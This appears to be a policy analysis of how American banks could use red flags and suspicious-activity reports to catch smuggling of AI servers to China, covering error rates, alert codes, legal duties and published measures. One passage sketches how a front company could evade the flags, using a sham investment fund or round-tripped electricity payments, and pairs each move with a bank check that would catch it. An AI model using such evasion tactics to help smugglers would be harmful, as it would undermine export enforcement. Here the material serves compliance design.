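Because there are 499 lawful payments for every diversion, even a 2% error rate produces many false alarms. The loose rule produces about 17 false alarms for each diversion it catches, while the strict rule produces 2.5.

The loose rule catches 40 more diversions but raises about 1,800 more false alarms, or 45 for each extra diversion. In Liminal's *The State of AML Compliance in 2026*, an industry survey on anti-money-laundering work, 53% of respondents spent at least an hour on each alert and a quarter spent at least four. The paperwork cost estimates in FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) imply about $49 an hour for the staff who review cases. At one to four hours each, those 45 extra reviews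 would cost roughly $2,200 to $8,800, very little compared with a server order worth millions.

But the bank bears that cost and gets almost none of the benefit. Lawful customers also have to answer intrusive questions or wait for their money, and a bank may close the accounts of every small hardware dealer to avoid the work. In an alert of 30 October 2026 on money services businesses, FinCEN cautioned institutions against assuming that everyone in a customer category carries the same risk, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026).

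The strict rule's advantage depends on the second flag removing nine out of ten false alarms. It won't do that if companies raise both flags just because they are new.

The results also depend on how common diversion is. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) describes a model that caught 60% of suspicious accounts and wrongly flagged 15% of innocent ones. Half of its alerts were correct, because 20% of the accounts in the artificial test data were suspicious. With the same error rates, the model would find 120 of the 200 diversions here but raise almost 15,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. If there were only 20 diversions instead of 200, the strict rule would catch eight and still raise about 200 false alarms.

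A drafter should therefore be wary of a single accuracy score. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) recommends counting alerts per 10,000 transactions and measuring how many true cases analysts would find by reviewing transactions from the highest score down. If the banks in the example have time for only 280 reviews, they would find about 16 diversions by choosing at random from the loose rule's alerts, but 80 by reviewing the strict rule's alerts. Banks with time left could then review the payments with only one flag, of which about one in 46 is a diversion.

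### Two buyers that look alike

A drafter can also test the list on buyers whose purpose is known. One hypothetical pair is a lawful cloud company and a front for a buyer in China, both in Johor, Malaysia. Both began business in mid-2026 and hold dollar accounts at the same American bank. In March 2027, each receives $20 million from Singapore and, eight days later, pays $18 million to the same manufacturer for 40 eight-chip servers.

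The cloud company has a BIS licence, rents space in a local data centre, and gets its money from an investment fund that owns 40% of its shares. The front company gets its money from a logistics firm and has no licence. It says it doesn't need one because its parent is American, but the parent is a Delaware company with a mailbox and no staff. The front company also shows the bank a forged lease for data-centre space.

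The general flags in the November 2023 notice from FinCEN and BIS hardly separate the two. Both companies have thin websites and pay for sensitive technology on open account. Both answer the bank's questions, and servers fit the stated business of each. The specimen list does better:

| Flag | Cloud company | Front company |
|---|---|---|
| G1: papers name AI hardware | Yes | Yes |
| G2: expensive computers, processor not named | No | No |
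| G3: large payment to a server company | Yes | Yes |
| C1: no use for servers | No | No |
| C2: new business | Yes | Yes |
| C3: refuses to answer | No | No, but it lies |
| C4: Chinese parent | No | None visible |
| C5: empty American parent | No | Yes |
| P1: foreign money soon leaves again | Yes | Yes |
| P2: payer has no role in the purchase | No | Yes |
| P3: Chinese payer replaced by a new one | No | No |
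| P4: no spending on running the servers | No | Yes, after six months |
| P5: large data-centre customers with Chinese parents | No | No |

Ten of the 13 flags have the same result for both companies. Each company triggers a goods flag along with customer and payment flags, so the bank would review both, and the lawful company would be a false alarm. The review would distinguish them, because an analyst can establish within days that the fund is a shareholder and the logistics firm isn't, and that only one company has a licence.

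Checking the American parent may be harder. FinCEN planned to hold ownership details for most American companies, but its March 2025 interim rule exempted about 99% of the entities previously required to report, according to GAO. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports GAO's conclusion that the Treasury has not dealt with the resulting gaps. The American Bankers Association says that banks can't be solely responsible for identifying owners. In this example, the analyst doesn't need the owner's name, because a parent with no staff or business is suspicious enough.

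A better-prepared front company could avoid all three flags. Its backer could send the money through an entity calling itself an investment fund, so the bank should ask what the fund received in return and look for shares or a loan agreement. The backer could also buy a small American company with a real business. To show running costs, the front company could pay an affiliate for electricity and get the money back. Electricity for 40 servers at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $29,000 a month before cooling, and six months of that is about 1% of the price of the servers. The bank would have to check that the money went to a real power company or data centre.

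The bank would also notice the missing running costs too late to stop the first shipment, in September 2027. It could still file a report before a second or third order.

### Measuring the real error rates

Testing flags on invented buyers can reveal bad design, but not how often the flags will be wrong. To estimate that, BIS could pick buyers from prosecuted cases and ask the banks that held their accounts which flags would have matched. Several banks could then run the list of flags on a large sample of hardware purchases they have no reason to doubt. They would need to give the government only totals, so customer records could stay at the banks. FinCEN Exchange, a voluntary partnership through which FinCEN already meets banks and investigators, could organise the test.

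Too few cases are known to measure the catch rate well. If a list caught five of the seven prosecuted schemes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. The test would also overstate the performance of any flag drawn from the cases themselves. P1 comes from Operation Gatekeeper, so it will catch Hao Global. Earthmade and the Singapore case are fairer tests because the specimen list does not rely on them.

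They are also harder tests because both buyers seemed to have a real technology business. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) notes that the records in five American prosecutions describe companies that appeared legitimate. If most of the test cases involved empty shell companies, the measured catch rate would be too high.

False alarms are easier to count, but the sample has to be large. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, a sample of 1,000 lawful purchases would produce about two false alarms, which is too few to distinguish 0.2% from 0.4%. A sample of 10,000 would produce about 20. The banks should also include many purchases by AI start-ups and new data centres, because a sample made up mostly of established companies buying office laptops would make the list look better than it is.

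### How often alerts become reports

The most detailed public figures on bank monitoring are almost ten years old and come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, an association of large banks. The 19 banks in the study reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing more than 640,000 SARs, or about one SAR for every 25 alerts. The association has an interest in showing that the rules are burdensome, but no official count is available.

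FinCEN used the same study in 2020 to estimate the work behind a SAR. At 13 of the banks, an average of 42% of the alerts that became cases after a first check led to a SAR. Together with the 4% figure, this suggests that analysts dismissed about nine in ten alerts at the first check. FinCEN noted that the SAR total included fraud reports while the alert total covered only money laundering. The share of money-laundering alerts that led to a SAR may therefore have been below 4%.

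Newer figures conflict. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms*, from October 2026, cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts are false positives. Those estimates fit the 2017 data and may be partly based on it. Liminal's 2026 survey found that only a quarter of banks had false-positive rates above 40%. Monitoring may have improved, but such a large gap suggests that the figures measure different things. A bank that counts only the cases that remain after its first check will report a much lower rate than one that counts every alert.

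These percentages don't measure how much crime the banks found, because an analyst can dismiss a real diversion or file a SAR on a lawful buyer. The strict rule's 28.6% is the share of alerts that are real diversions, so it can't be compared directly with the 4% of alerts that banks chose to report.

The time needed to file a SAR is also disputed. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* says banks in a 2024 Bank Policy Institute survey spent an average of 21.41 hours on each report, against FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. The figures may differ partly because they count different work. FinCEN's 2020 calculation, which also comes to 1.98 hours, leaves out the monitoring system, the first check of alerts and the research needed to build a case, the stages where a bad red flag wastes the most time.

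### How often investigators use the reports

Among banks that kept track in 2017, a median of 4% of SARs led to follow-up questions from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 640,000 reports, about one alert in 600 would have led to a question. But an investigator can use a report without contacting the bank, so the rate of use was probably higher.

FinCEN's review of fiscal year 2025, the newest official source, counts about 20,000 SARs that named people or companies under investigation in five FBI programmes, or 0.4% of the 4.8 million SARs filed that year. The count leaves out the FBI's other programmes and every other agency. In total, 464 agencies can search the database. The share of active FBI investigations linked to a SAR or a report of a large cash transaction ranged from 15.1% in international terrorism to 47.6% in organised drug crime.

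About 1,400 users of the database also answered a FinCEN survey, and 86% said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. People who find the database helpful were probably more willing to respond.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that SARs have become less valuable for four years in a row, citing the share of IRS criminal investigations that began with one. Cato gives the 2025 share as 11.7%, but that figure covers all Bank Secrecy Act reports. SARs started 89.3% of those investigations, or about 10.4% of all IRS criminal investigations. The IRS prefers to cite the nearly 80% of investigations whose main subject appeared in a SAR. That doesn't show the SAR helped, since a bank may have filed it after the investigation began.

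The government can't settle the argument because it has kept poor records. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) quotes GAO's finding that agencies "largely do not collect" data on how they use the reports or how the reports affect cases. FinCEN therefore can't tell banks which filings were useful. GAO (2024) found that financial institutions wanted more updates on priority threats and more advice on writing useful SARs.

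BIS had used nearly a fifth of the reports filed under the Russian key term by December 2023, compared with the 4% of reports that drew follow-up questions in 2017. The two measures differ, but it makes sense that a small, well-labelled set of reports would get more attention.

In Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a lawyer at Adams & Reese writes that filings have often left out information investigators needed, and that some described activity too minor to need a SAR. A drafter could check for such omissions by asking a few analysts to write a sample report on the front company in Johor. If they mention a new customer and a large wire transfer but omit the servers, the logistics firm and the American parent, the alert needs clearer instructions.

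### What banks say about export-control flags

Bankers' main complaint is that they lack the data to catch evasion. At an April 2024 webinar covered in Export Compliance Daily's *Banks Need Better Data to Catch Export Control Evasion, Industry Official Says* (2024), Frank Calestino of Bank of America said that most major banks can stop a payment involving a listed party, but that evasion is harder to find. "It's getting to the hit that's the challenge", he said, because ordinary screening won't find a company that isn't on a list.

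Kharon, a data firm that co-hosted the webinar, gave the example of Sinno Group, a Hong Kong company that was not on any American list but whose owner also owned a supplier on the Entity List. Sinno Group also shared an address with another unlisted company, which Kharon said had shipped semiconductor parts to Russia. A bank with ownership and shipping records could connect these facts quickly, while one with only a payment message would see an unfamiliar name. Kharon has a commercial reason to stress this difference because it sells this kind of data, but the example still fairly illustrates what name screening misses.

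David Wolff, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, told the same audience that banks' export-control teams had far fewer people and less expertise than their sanctions teams. He saw a "disconnect" between the information regulators think banks have and what banks actually have. Calestino also said banks had no regulatory mandate to do the necessary work, and wanted the government to separate what it requires from what it requests.

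BIS's October 2024 guidance answered part of that complaint by singling out the flags that matter most, but it did not give banks the missing data. It also increased the pressure to act on weak evidence. National Law Review warns that each exported item can count as a separate violation, so penalties can add up quickly. A nervous bank may respond by filing on every match, but Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley said in 2025, according to PYMNTS, that SARs should provide the most useful information and not overwhelm the system.

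Banks can already get lists of companies that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia. A similar list of companies that have sent AI servers to China would probably help them more than several extra red flags. BIS could start with companies named in court cases and add others from trade data, though it would have to make clear that licensed H200 sales are lawful.

### What American banks cannot see

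Sales in renminbi between Asian companies may never involve an American bank. The same is true of dollar sales if both companies hold accounts at one foreign bank, which can move the money on its own books. Red flags can't help detect a payment if no bank that handles it reads the alert.

When chips are diverted inside a large lawful business, the bank sees the payment but nothing is wrong with it. Suppose a cloud company buys 1,000 servers at $400,000 each, runs 950 and sends 50, worth $20 million, to China. The company has real customers, and its electricity bill would be only 5% lower than expected, which is well within the error of any estimate a bank could make. Only an inspection or the company's own records would reveal the diversion.

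Rented computing power is also hard for banks to detect. A Chinese customer can pay the data centre through a subsidiary or reseller. The bank can't tell from a cloud bill how many chips the customer used, so it can't tell whether the November 2026 threshold applies.

Even within the United States, the evidence may be spread across several banks. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered institutions share information about suspected money laundering. More than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN, but only about 65,000 SARs, 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing.

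### Whether the gaps defeat the purpose

These gaps support a serious argument against issuing the alert. The catch rates above apply only to payments that American banks handle. If a quarter of diverted orders involve such a bank, as guessed earlier, a strict rule that catches 40% of those orders would catch only 10% of all diverted orders, and the loose rule would catch 15%. Smugglers can also read a public alert and change how they pay, and the largest networks are best able to do so.

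Some researchers conclude that the evidence needs to come from the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume diversion through third countries can be detected and access through the cloud can be blocked, but provide no way to do either. It argues that mechanisms built into the hardware are necessary to close this gap. *5G CATS* likewise argues that export controls govern sales without verifying where the chips end up, and proposes authorising chips over a mobile network. If such a system worked, it could find a server whether its buyer had paid in dollars, renminbi or cash, but it would not cover the many chips already sold without it.

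The payments also leave more records than the argument accounts for. Before anyone can smuggle the servers, someone has to buy them from a manufacturer or a major dealer, who will often want dollars. Hao Global used an American account to pay Lenovo, and prosecutors say payments in the New York case passed through banks in Manhattan. Those records would remain even if a later buyer paid in renminbi.

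The Russian reports show that American institutions can also learn something about deals between foreign companies. FinCEN describes a network of companies in the United Arab Emirates, some of them banking in Hong Kong, that moved electronics to Russia through third countries. Another report concerned a machinery wholesaler in Singapore that was controlled by two Russian citizens and received wires from four Russian entities. One institution saw an Emirati electronics retailer dealing with companies in unrelated businesses from Estonia to Kyrgyzstan, but in several such reports the filer couldn't work out what the payments were for.

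The high price of AI hardware also helps detection. A smuggler can easily split $20,000 worth of capacitors among several small orders, but 40 servers cost about $18 million however the buyer divides the payments. A few large orders give banks fewer chances to notice something, but each chance matters more because one useful report could lead investigators to the supplier, the freight forwarder and the people who provided the money.

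Smugglers also tend to order more than once. If each order had an independent 10% chance of detection, a network that placed ten orders would have a 65% chance of being detected at least once. In practice the chances aren't independent. A network that pays entirely in renminbi through Hong Kong will be as hard to detect on its tenth order as on its first. If a network keeps using the same American account, its bank has ten chances to ask about the servers.

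## Issuing the alert: legal basis, reporting code and follow-up

By early December 2026, FinCEN had apparently published no alert or key term specifically for AI chips. The list of key terms that FinCEN (2026) last updated in July includes no such term, and FinCEN's later alerts that year cover other subjects. An alert issued on 15 October concerns Iranian abuse of religious charities (Newsroom America, *Treasury Sanctions Iraqi Bank and Iranian Offshore Lenders*, 2026), and one issued two weeks later concerns cross-border payments involving US money services businesses (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Issues Alert and Notice to Support New Fraud Prevention Measures*, 2026). A bank that suspects chip diversion should therefore still use FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT. FinCEN also sends banks some confidential advisories, so one on chips could exist.

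### The aviation-parts alert

The closest precedent is FIN-2026-Alert006, which FinCEN (2026) issued on 8 September 2026 to help banks detect Iran's purchases of aircraft and aircraft parts. Banks could already report such purchases under the key term FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, but FinCEN created a separate key term for this alert, FIN-2026-IRANAIR. It would have to do the same for chips, which are also one class of goods within that broader category.

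The four-page alert describes front companies that pose as technology, aviation or logistics firms, buy parts from Western suppliers and send them to Iran through freight forwarders in places such as Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. It gives seven red flags but no customs codes or start date. Several flags mention jurisdictions at high risk of transshipment to Iran, but the alert doesn't list those jurisdictions.

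Most of the flags combine several facts. The first describes a recently incorporated company in a high-risk jurisdiction, with opaque ownership and little online presence, that makes many purchases of aircraft parts from Western firms. Any one of these facts would describe thousands of honest companies. A chip alert could combine facts in the same way, for example by describing a company less than two years old that receives money from abroad and sends a similar sum to a server maker within ten days. But a company missing one of the facts no longer fits the flag, so two or three facts per flag are probably enough.

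Another flag, which would need little change for chips, is a customer who claims to have permission from BIS or from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury's sanctions office, but doesn't provide a copy. FinCEN adds that public aviation databases may show that aircraft the company once handled later went to Iran. Servers have no such public record, which is one reason a bank would have to rely more on the licence and the source of the money.

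The precedent is also weaker because a Chinese company that buys H200s may have a licence. The United States restricts almost all trade with Iran, so a bank that finds an Iranian airline behind an order for American parts needs little more evidence of a violation. FinCEN could write the aviation alert alone, but a chip alert would need BIS to provide and update the product list.

On the day of the alert, OFAC sanctioned 36 companies and people for supporting Iran's aviation sector, according to FinCEN. Banks therefore received names they could screen immediately, along with flags that need more judgement. BIS could likewise add chip diverters to the Entity List on the day a chip alert comes out. A good date might be 17 February 2027, the deadline for existing data centres to get licences under the November controls described in *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third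 countries* (Gonzalez, 2026). Before then, a bank could easily mistake lawful rental payments for violations.

### A new code or the old one

The usual argument for a new code is that it would let FinCEN count the chip reports, which an analyst could also do by hand. Banks filed only about 250 reports under FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT in its first eleven months. If each took 15 minutes to read, she could pick out the chip cases in about 63 hours. A code is more useful when the narrative doesn't name the goods. A bank that has seen only "computer equipment" on an invoice, but suspects AI servers because of the price, can use the code to report that suspicion.

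A new code would also get banks' attention, which is probably the better reason for having one. Banks tend to update their training and software when FinCEN publishes something new, and a request in a box in a 2023 notice is easy to overlook.

The main argument against adding a code is that banks already have too many. FinCEN's list has almost 90 entries, the oldest from 2009, and only four are labeled "rescinded". FinCEN added seven in the first seven months of 2026. It also issued at least eight alerts by the end of October, compared with three in all of 2025.

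The codes don't follow one pattern either. Some name the subject, such as FIN-2026-FSAFRAUD for student-aid fraud. Others consist of the document's number, such as FIN-2026-Alert002, or put an abbreviation first, such as HCF-2026-A001 for health-care fraud. An analyst with a suspicious payment from an Iranian front company could plausibly choose among six:

- IRAN FIN-2018-A006
- IRANTF-2024-A001
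- IRAN-2025-A002
- FIN-2026-Alert002
- FIN-2026-IRANAIR
- FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT

Investigators can still find a report with the wrong code by searching for a name or account, but FinCEN won't count it under the right one. A new code can also distort the count for an old one. The aviation alert doesn't mention FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, so some banks will presumably use only the new code for aircraft parts. The number of reports under the old code could then fall even if smuggling doesn't.

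FinCEN could avoid most of these problems by asking banks to write both codes on a chip report. It has often paired a broad term with a specific one. For example, its 2024 advisory on fentanyl ingredients uses "FENTANYL FIN-2024-A002", so a search for "FENTANYL" also finds reports from the 2019 advisory. A second code takes a few seconds to type. A chip code seems worth having if FinCEN asks banks for both.

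The code's name should still work if the terminology changes. US agencies have begun to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "AI", so something like FIN-2027-ADVCHIP would be safer than a code that abbreviates either term. The same code could cover rented computing power if banks add "remote access" to the narrative. A bank that suspects evasion but has no reason to think the goods are chips should use the old code alone.

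The instructions also need to be consistent throughout the alert. The aviation alert asks banks on its first page to put the key term in both field 2 and the narrative, but at the end it mentions only field 2.

### What makes a payment reportable

Banks' duty to report comes from the SAR regulation, not the alert, which helps them recognise payments that the regulation already covers. Payments for diverted chips are covered because exporting the chips without a required licence violates the EAR, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

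The regulation refers to funds from illegal activity, but a Chinese buyer may pay for smuggled servers with money it earned lawfully. The federal money-laundering statute helps close this gap. It prohibits sending money into or out of the United States with intent to promote certain listed crimes, including smuggling goods out of the country, even if the money was earned lawfully. If a Hong Kong company wires $1.5 million to Texas to pay for servers it plans to smuggle, the transfer itself can be money laundering. A chip alert should explain this in a sentence, because analysts who normally look for criminal profits may otherwise dismiss a payment from a profitable company.

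Purely domestic AI development is different. If a company in Nevada spends $500 million on 1,250 servers and uses their 10,000 chips to train a very powerful model in its own American data centre, it needs no export licence because it exports nothing. The payments are enormous, but they have an obvious business purpose. Even if the bank's staff think the model could be dangerous, they have no suspected violation to report unless something else is wrong, such as stolen funds or a false loan application.

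Congress could change that with a law requiring a licence or registration for large-scale AI development. For banks to have much the same duty as they have for diverted chips, the law would have to do the following:

- prohibit specific acts without a licence or registration, such as operating more than a stated amount of computing power;
- make wilful violations a crime, since bank regulators' own SAR rules cover suspected crimes;
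- prohibit evasion, such as splitting a cluster among several companies with the same owner;
- add the offence to the list in the money-laundering statute, so that clean money sent from abroad to fund it is covered too.

Whether banks could help would depend largely on what the rules prohibit. Many proposals for regulating AI use the number of calculations in a training run, and a common threshold is 10^26. If the Nevada company's chips are H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed, they perform about 4 × 10^18 calculations a second and would take almost ten months to reach 10^26. The company would cross the threshold if it trained one model for a year but not if it trained three models for four months each, and its payments for servers and electricity would look the same either way.

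Breaches of a limit on the computing power a company owns or rents would be easier to detect, because a bank can estimate that power from purchases and rental contracts. The law could also require the government to publish a register of licensed developers. A bank could then check a customer in minutes and would have less reason to treat every AI company as suspicious. Federal law already treats money transmitters similarly, making it a crime in itself to operate without the required registration or licence.

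Banks would have little to look for under other kinds of AI law. If a law required developers to test their models or publish safety plans, a bank that learned of a wilful violation might have to report it, but an ordinary payment would not show that a company had skipped a test.

### When a bank must also stop the payment

Filing a SAR doesn't protect a bank that continues to finance an illegal export. General Prohibition 10 bars the bank from doing so with knowledge of the violation, and BIS's October 2024 guidance explains when red flags can amount to knowledge. Davis Polk's *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* notes that the guidance implies a significant expansion of banks' obligations, although BIS adopted no new regulations. The table therefore separates what the prohibition requires from what BIS recommends.

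| What the bank knows | What it should do about payments |
|---|---|
| Ordinary red flags that make a payment suspicious | It may process the payment and report afterwards |
| A party matches a list that BIS wants banks to screen before payment | BIS recommends holding the payment until the bank establishes that the export is lawful |
| After a payment, the bank finds one of the four strongest red flags and can't resolve it | BIS recommends refusing further transactions with those parties |
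| BIS provides information, after a SAR, that establishes a violation | The bank must stop financing or servicing the goods |
| The bank already knows of a violation, or is aware of a high probability of one | The bank must refuse the payment |

In every row, the bank must also file a SAR if the transaction meets the reporting test.

Entity List companies marked "footnote 4" are the most relevant part of the screening lists for AI chips. BIS introduced this label in October 2022 for Chinese organisations involved in supercomputing, and it extends US controls to more foreign-made goods bound for them. Diverters will rarely put such a name on a payment, but if one appears and a bank misses it, the bank will have trouble justifying the mistake.

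The third row is the hardest to apply. Suppose a bank pays $18 million to a server maker on behalf of a Malaysian customer, then asks who will use the servers. The customer refuses to say, so the bank files a SAR on 1 March. On 10 March the customer asks the bank to send another $18 million. The SAR shows that the bank knew about the refusal by 1 March. BIS's guidance recommends declining the second payment unless the bank can resolve the question. If the SAR had mentioned only a new company and a thin website, the bank could normally have made the payment and kept monitoring the account.

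A bank can't expect BIS to approve the payment instead, because BIS doesn't generally authorise transactions that the prohibition would block. If the customer has applied for a licence, the bank can ask for the application number and check the application's status in STELA, BIS's online tracking system. The bank should still read the licence, since a smuggler could copy a genuine number from someone else's application.

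Bank regulators and FinCEN said in a joint statement in September 2026 that banks may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of its funds, and may discuss the underlying facts and documents (summarised in Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). An analyst who is worried about revealing a SAR can therefore still ask for an export licence, as long as she doesn't explain that she needs it for a SAR.

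General Prohibition 10 also applies to foreign banks that never file reports with FinCEN. A bank in Singapore that knowingly finances the resale of H200s to a Chinese company can violate it even if the payment is in renminbi. BIS may find it hard to prove what a foreign bank knew, but many such banks need access to dollars, so they have reason to be careful. BIS could send them the same product list and red flags in a companion notice.

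A chip alert should explain in a short table or box which of these steps the law requires and which BIS only recommends.

### Getting the reports to someone who can use them

BIS receives SARs through FinCEN, so the agencies should agree in advance how quickly a chip report will reach an export-enforcement agent. Ideally, BIS would learn of each new report automatically instead of having to search for the code.

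BIS also needs enough staff to follow up on the reports. If banks file five chip reports a week, a third deserve further work, and each of those takes 40 hours, BIS needs about 67 hours of work a week, or nearly two full-time people. At 20 reports a week, it would need about seven. These figures are only illustrative, but the agencies should make a similar estimate before they issue the alert, because better red flags will only add to the backlog if nobody has time to read the reports.

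FinCEN has a hotline that gets information to law enforcement quickly in urgent cases, such as when servers are about to leave the country. The alert should list the hotline's number next to BIS's number.

The hotline became more important in November 2026, when an intruder gained access to some of FinCEN's systems. *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (Otto, 2026) reports that the filing website and hotline kept working but that FinCEN took some other systems offline. *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that FinCEN extended the deadline for affected filers to 30 December and had not said what the intruder saw. If the stolen data included SARs on smuggling networks, some of those networks could learn that banks had noticed them. The extension will also push some reports into a later month, so FinCEN shouldn't use the end of 2026 as a baseline for judging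 a new alert.

### Sharing information between banks

A buyer can hide the most useful pattern in the prosecuted cases by using two banks. For example, a Houston company might receive $5 million from Hong Kong at its first bank, move the money to its own account at a second bank, and pay a server maker from there. The first bank sees foreign money followed by an ordinary transfer, while the second sees an American company buying computers with its own money.

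If both banks have registered under section 314(b), the second can ask the first where the money came from, and the law protects them from liability for sharing the answer. Money laundering includes sending money from abroad to promote smuggling, so a chip alert should state that suspected diversion can qualify as money laundering.

Sharing has become more useful because FinCEN no longer requires US companies to report their owners, a change that became permanent in August 2026. The first bank may have identified the company's owner when it opened the account, and may know that the same person is behind three other hardware dealers. According to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN issued guidance on sharing information across borders in September 2025. This could help an American bank that needs to ask a bank in Singapore about its customer.

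### Telling banks what worked

Banks can't learn which details matter if they never hear what happened to their reports. FinCEN (2026) set a good example on 3 September 2026 by publishing an analysis of online investment scams with a new alert. The analysis covers 33,904 reports, filed from September 2023 to December 2025, and $12.7 billion in suspicious activity. *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* (Greig, 2026) states that about 1,300 institutions filed the reports and that an institution typically saw only one phase of a scam. Banks that process payments for servers have the same problem, so an analysis that joins the phases would tell them something they couldn't work out alone.

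The scam analysis came almost exactly three years after FinCEN's first alert on the subject. That delay would be too long for chips, because products and licence rules change much faster. FinCEN's work on Iranian shadow banking shows that it can move more quickly. In November 2026, it published an analysis of transactions through the end of that August, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026).

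In that analysis, FinCEN ranked the routes by the countries of the sending and receiving banks. About $2.6 billion went from banks in mainland China to banks in the United Arab Emirates, and about $981 million from Singapore to the Emirates. A similar table for chips would show banks which routes to watch.

The Iranian total of $14.7 billion over 20 months averages about $8.8 billion a year, close to the $9 billion that FinCEN found for 2024. The true figure may be higher, since banks will probably report some of the 2026 transactions later.

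### The proposed changes to banks' programmes

In April 2026, FinCEN and three bank regulators proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. Announcing the April proposal, Bessent said Washington had asked banks to measure success "by the volume of paperwork", according to FinCEN. The rules were still proposals in late October. FinCEN has suggested giving banks 12 months to comply once it issues a final rule, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, so the rules may not affect banks until 2028.

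Under the proposals, regulators would focus on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones. According to JD Supra, FinCEN accepts that even an effective programme can't detect every illicit transaction. A bank might therefore feel safe moving analysts from routine alerts to a few large hardware payments. But it might also ignore a specialised chip alert, since missing two or three server purchases would hardly count as a systemic failure.

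Which of these happens may depend on FinCEN's national priorities, its list of the threats it considers most important. Banks would have to review the list and build the relevant priorities into their risk assessments. According to DLA Piper (2026), superficial treatment wouldn't be enough, and a bank would have to explain why a priority does or doesn't matter to its business. The 2021 list included the financing of weapons proliferation, which is the closest heading to chip diversion but doesn't clearly cover a commercial AI company. If FinCEN added the diversion of advanced technology, a bank that lends to data centres would find that priority hard to ignore.

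The proposals wouldn't soften BIS's General Prohibition 10. Banks could therefore face less risk over an imperfect monitoring programme, but the same risk as now if they handled a payment they knew was linked to an export violation. This is fairly sensible for chips because it encourages banks to look closely at a few serious cases.

### What the agencies could publish

FinCEN and BIS should choose their measures before issuing the alert, so that they can't later pick whichever figures look best. They could publish the following once a year without revealing any individual SAR:

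| Measure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with the chip code, and the number of institutions filing them | Whether banks noticed the alert | Nervous banks may file weak reports |
| Share of reports that identify the product, the quantity and the source of the money | Whether the filing instructions worked | A bank can identify the wrong product |
| Median time from payment to report, and from report to a BIS agent | Whether reports arrive soon enough to stop later orders | A good median can hide some very slow cases |
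| Reports that opened a case, advanced one, supported an Entity List addition or led to a detention, each counted separately | What investigators did with them | One report can count several times |
| Share of prosecuted schemes that a bank reported before the investigation began | How often banks noticed diversion by themselves | Prosecuted cases are few and unrepresentative |
| Reviews that a sample of banks carried out for each chip report | The cost to banks and customers | Banks define a review differently |

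The fifth measure would be the most informative. Outsiders can't tell whether banks reported any of the seven prosecuted schemes early, but the agencies can check. If banks had reported four, the main problem would be what happened to the reports. If they had reported none, the red flags or the banks' data would need more work. FinCEN should combine several years of cases before publishing the figure, since a total of one or two might reveal who filed.

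The number of reports is the easiest measure to publish but among the least useful by itself, because a small share of reports can account for most of the money, as with human smuggling. Dollar totals can be mistaken for confirmed theft. FinCEN described the $12.7 billion in its scam analysis as suspicious activity, while Greig's article describes it as money stolen from Americans. For chips, FinCEN should publish the median as well as the total, exclude duplicate and amended reports, and state how much of the money BIS later linked to a violation.

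The agencies could also plan to review the code after two years. They might withdraw it if BIS had used fewer than one in ten of the reports carrying it, or if banks were applying it mainly to lawful sales. The one-in-ten threshold is arbitrary, but it is well below the share of Russian reports BIS had used by December 2023, which was a fifth. Reports already filed would remain searchable, and banks could go back to using FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT alone.
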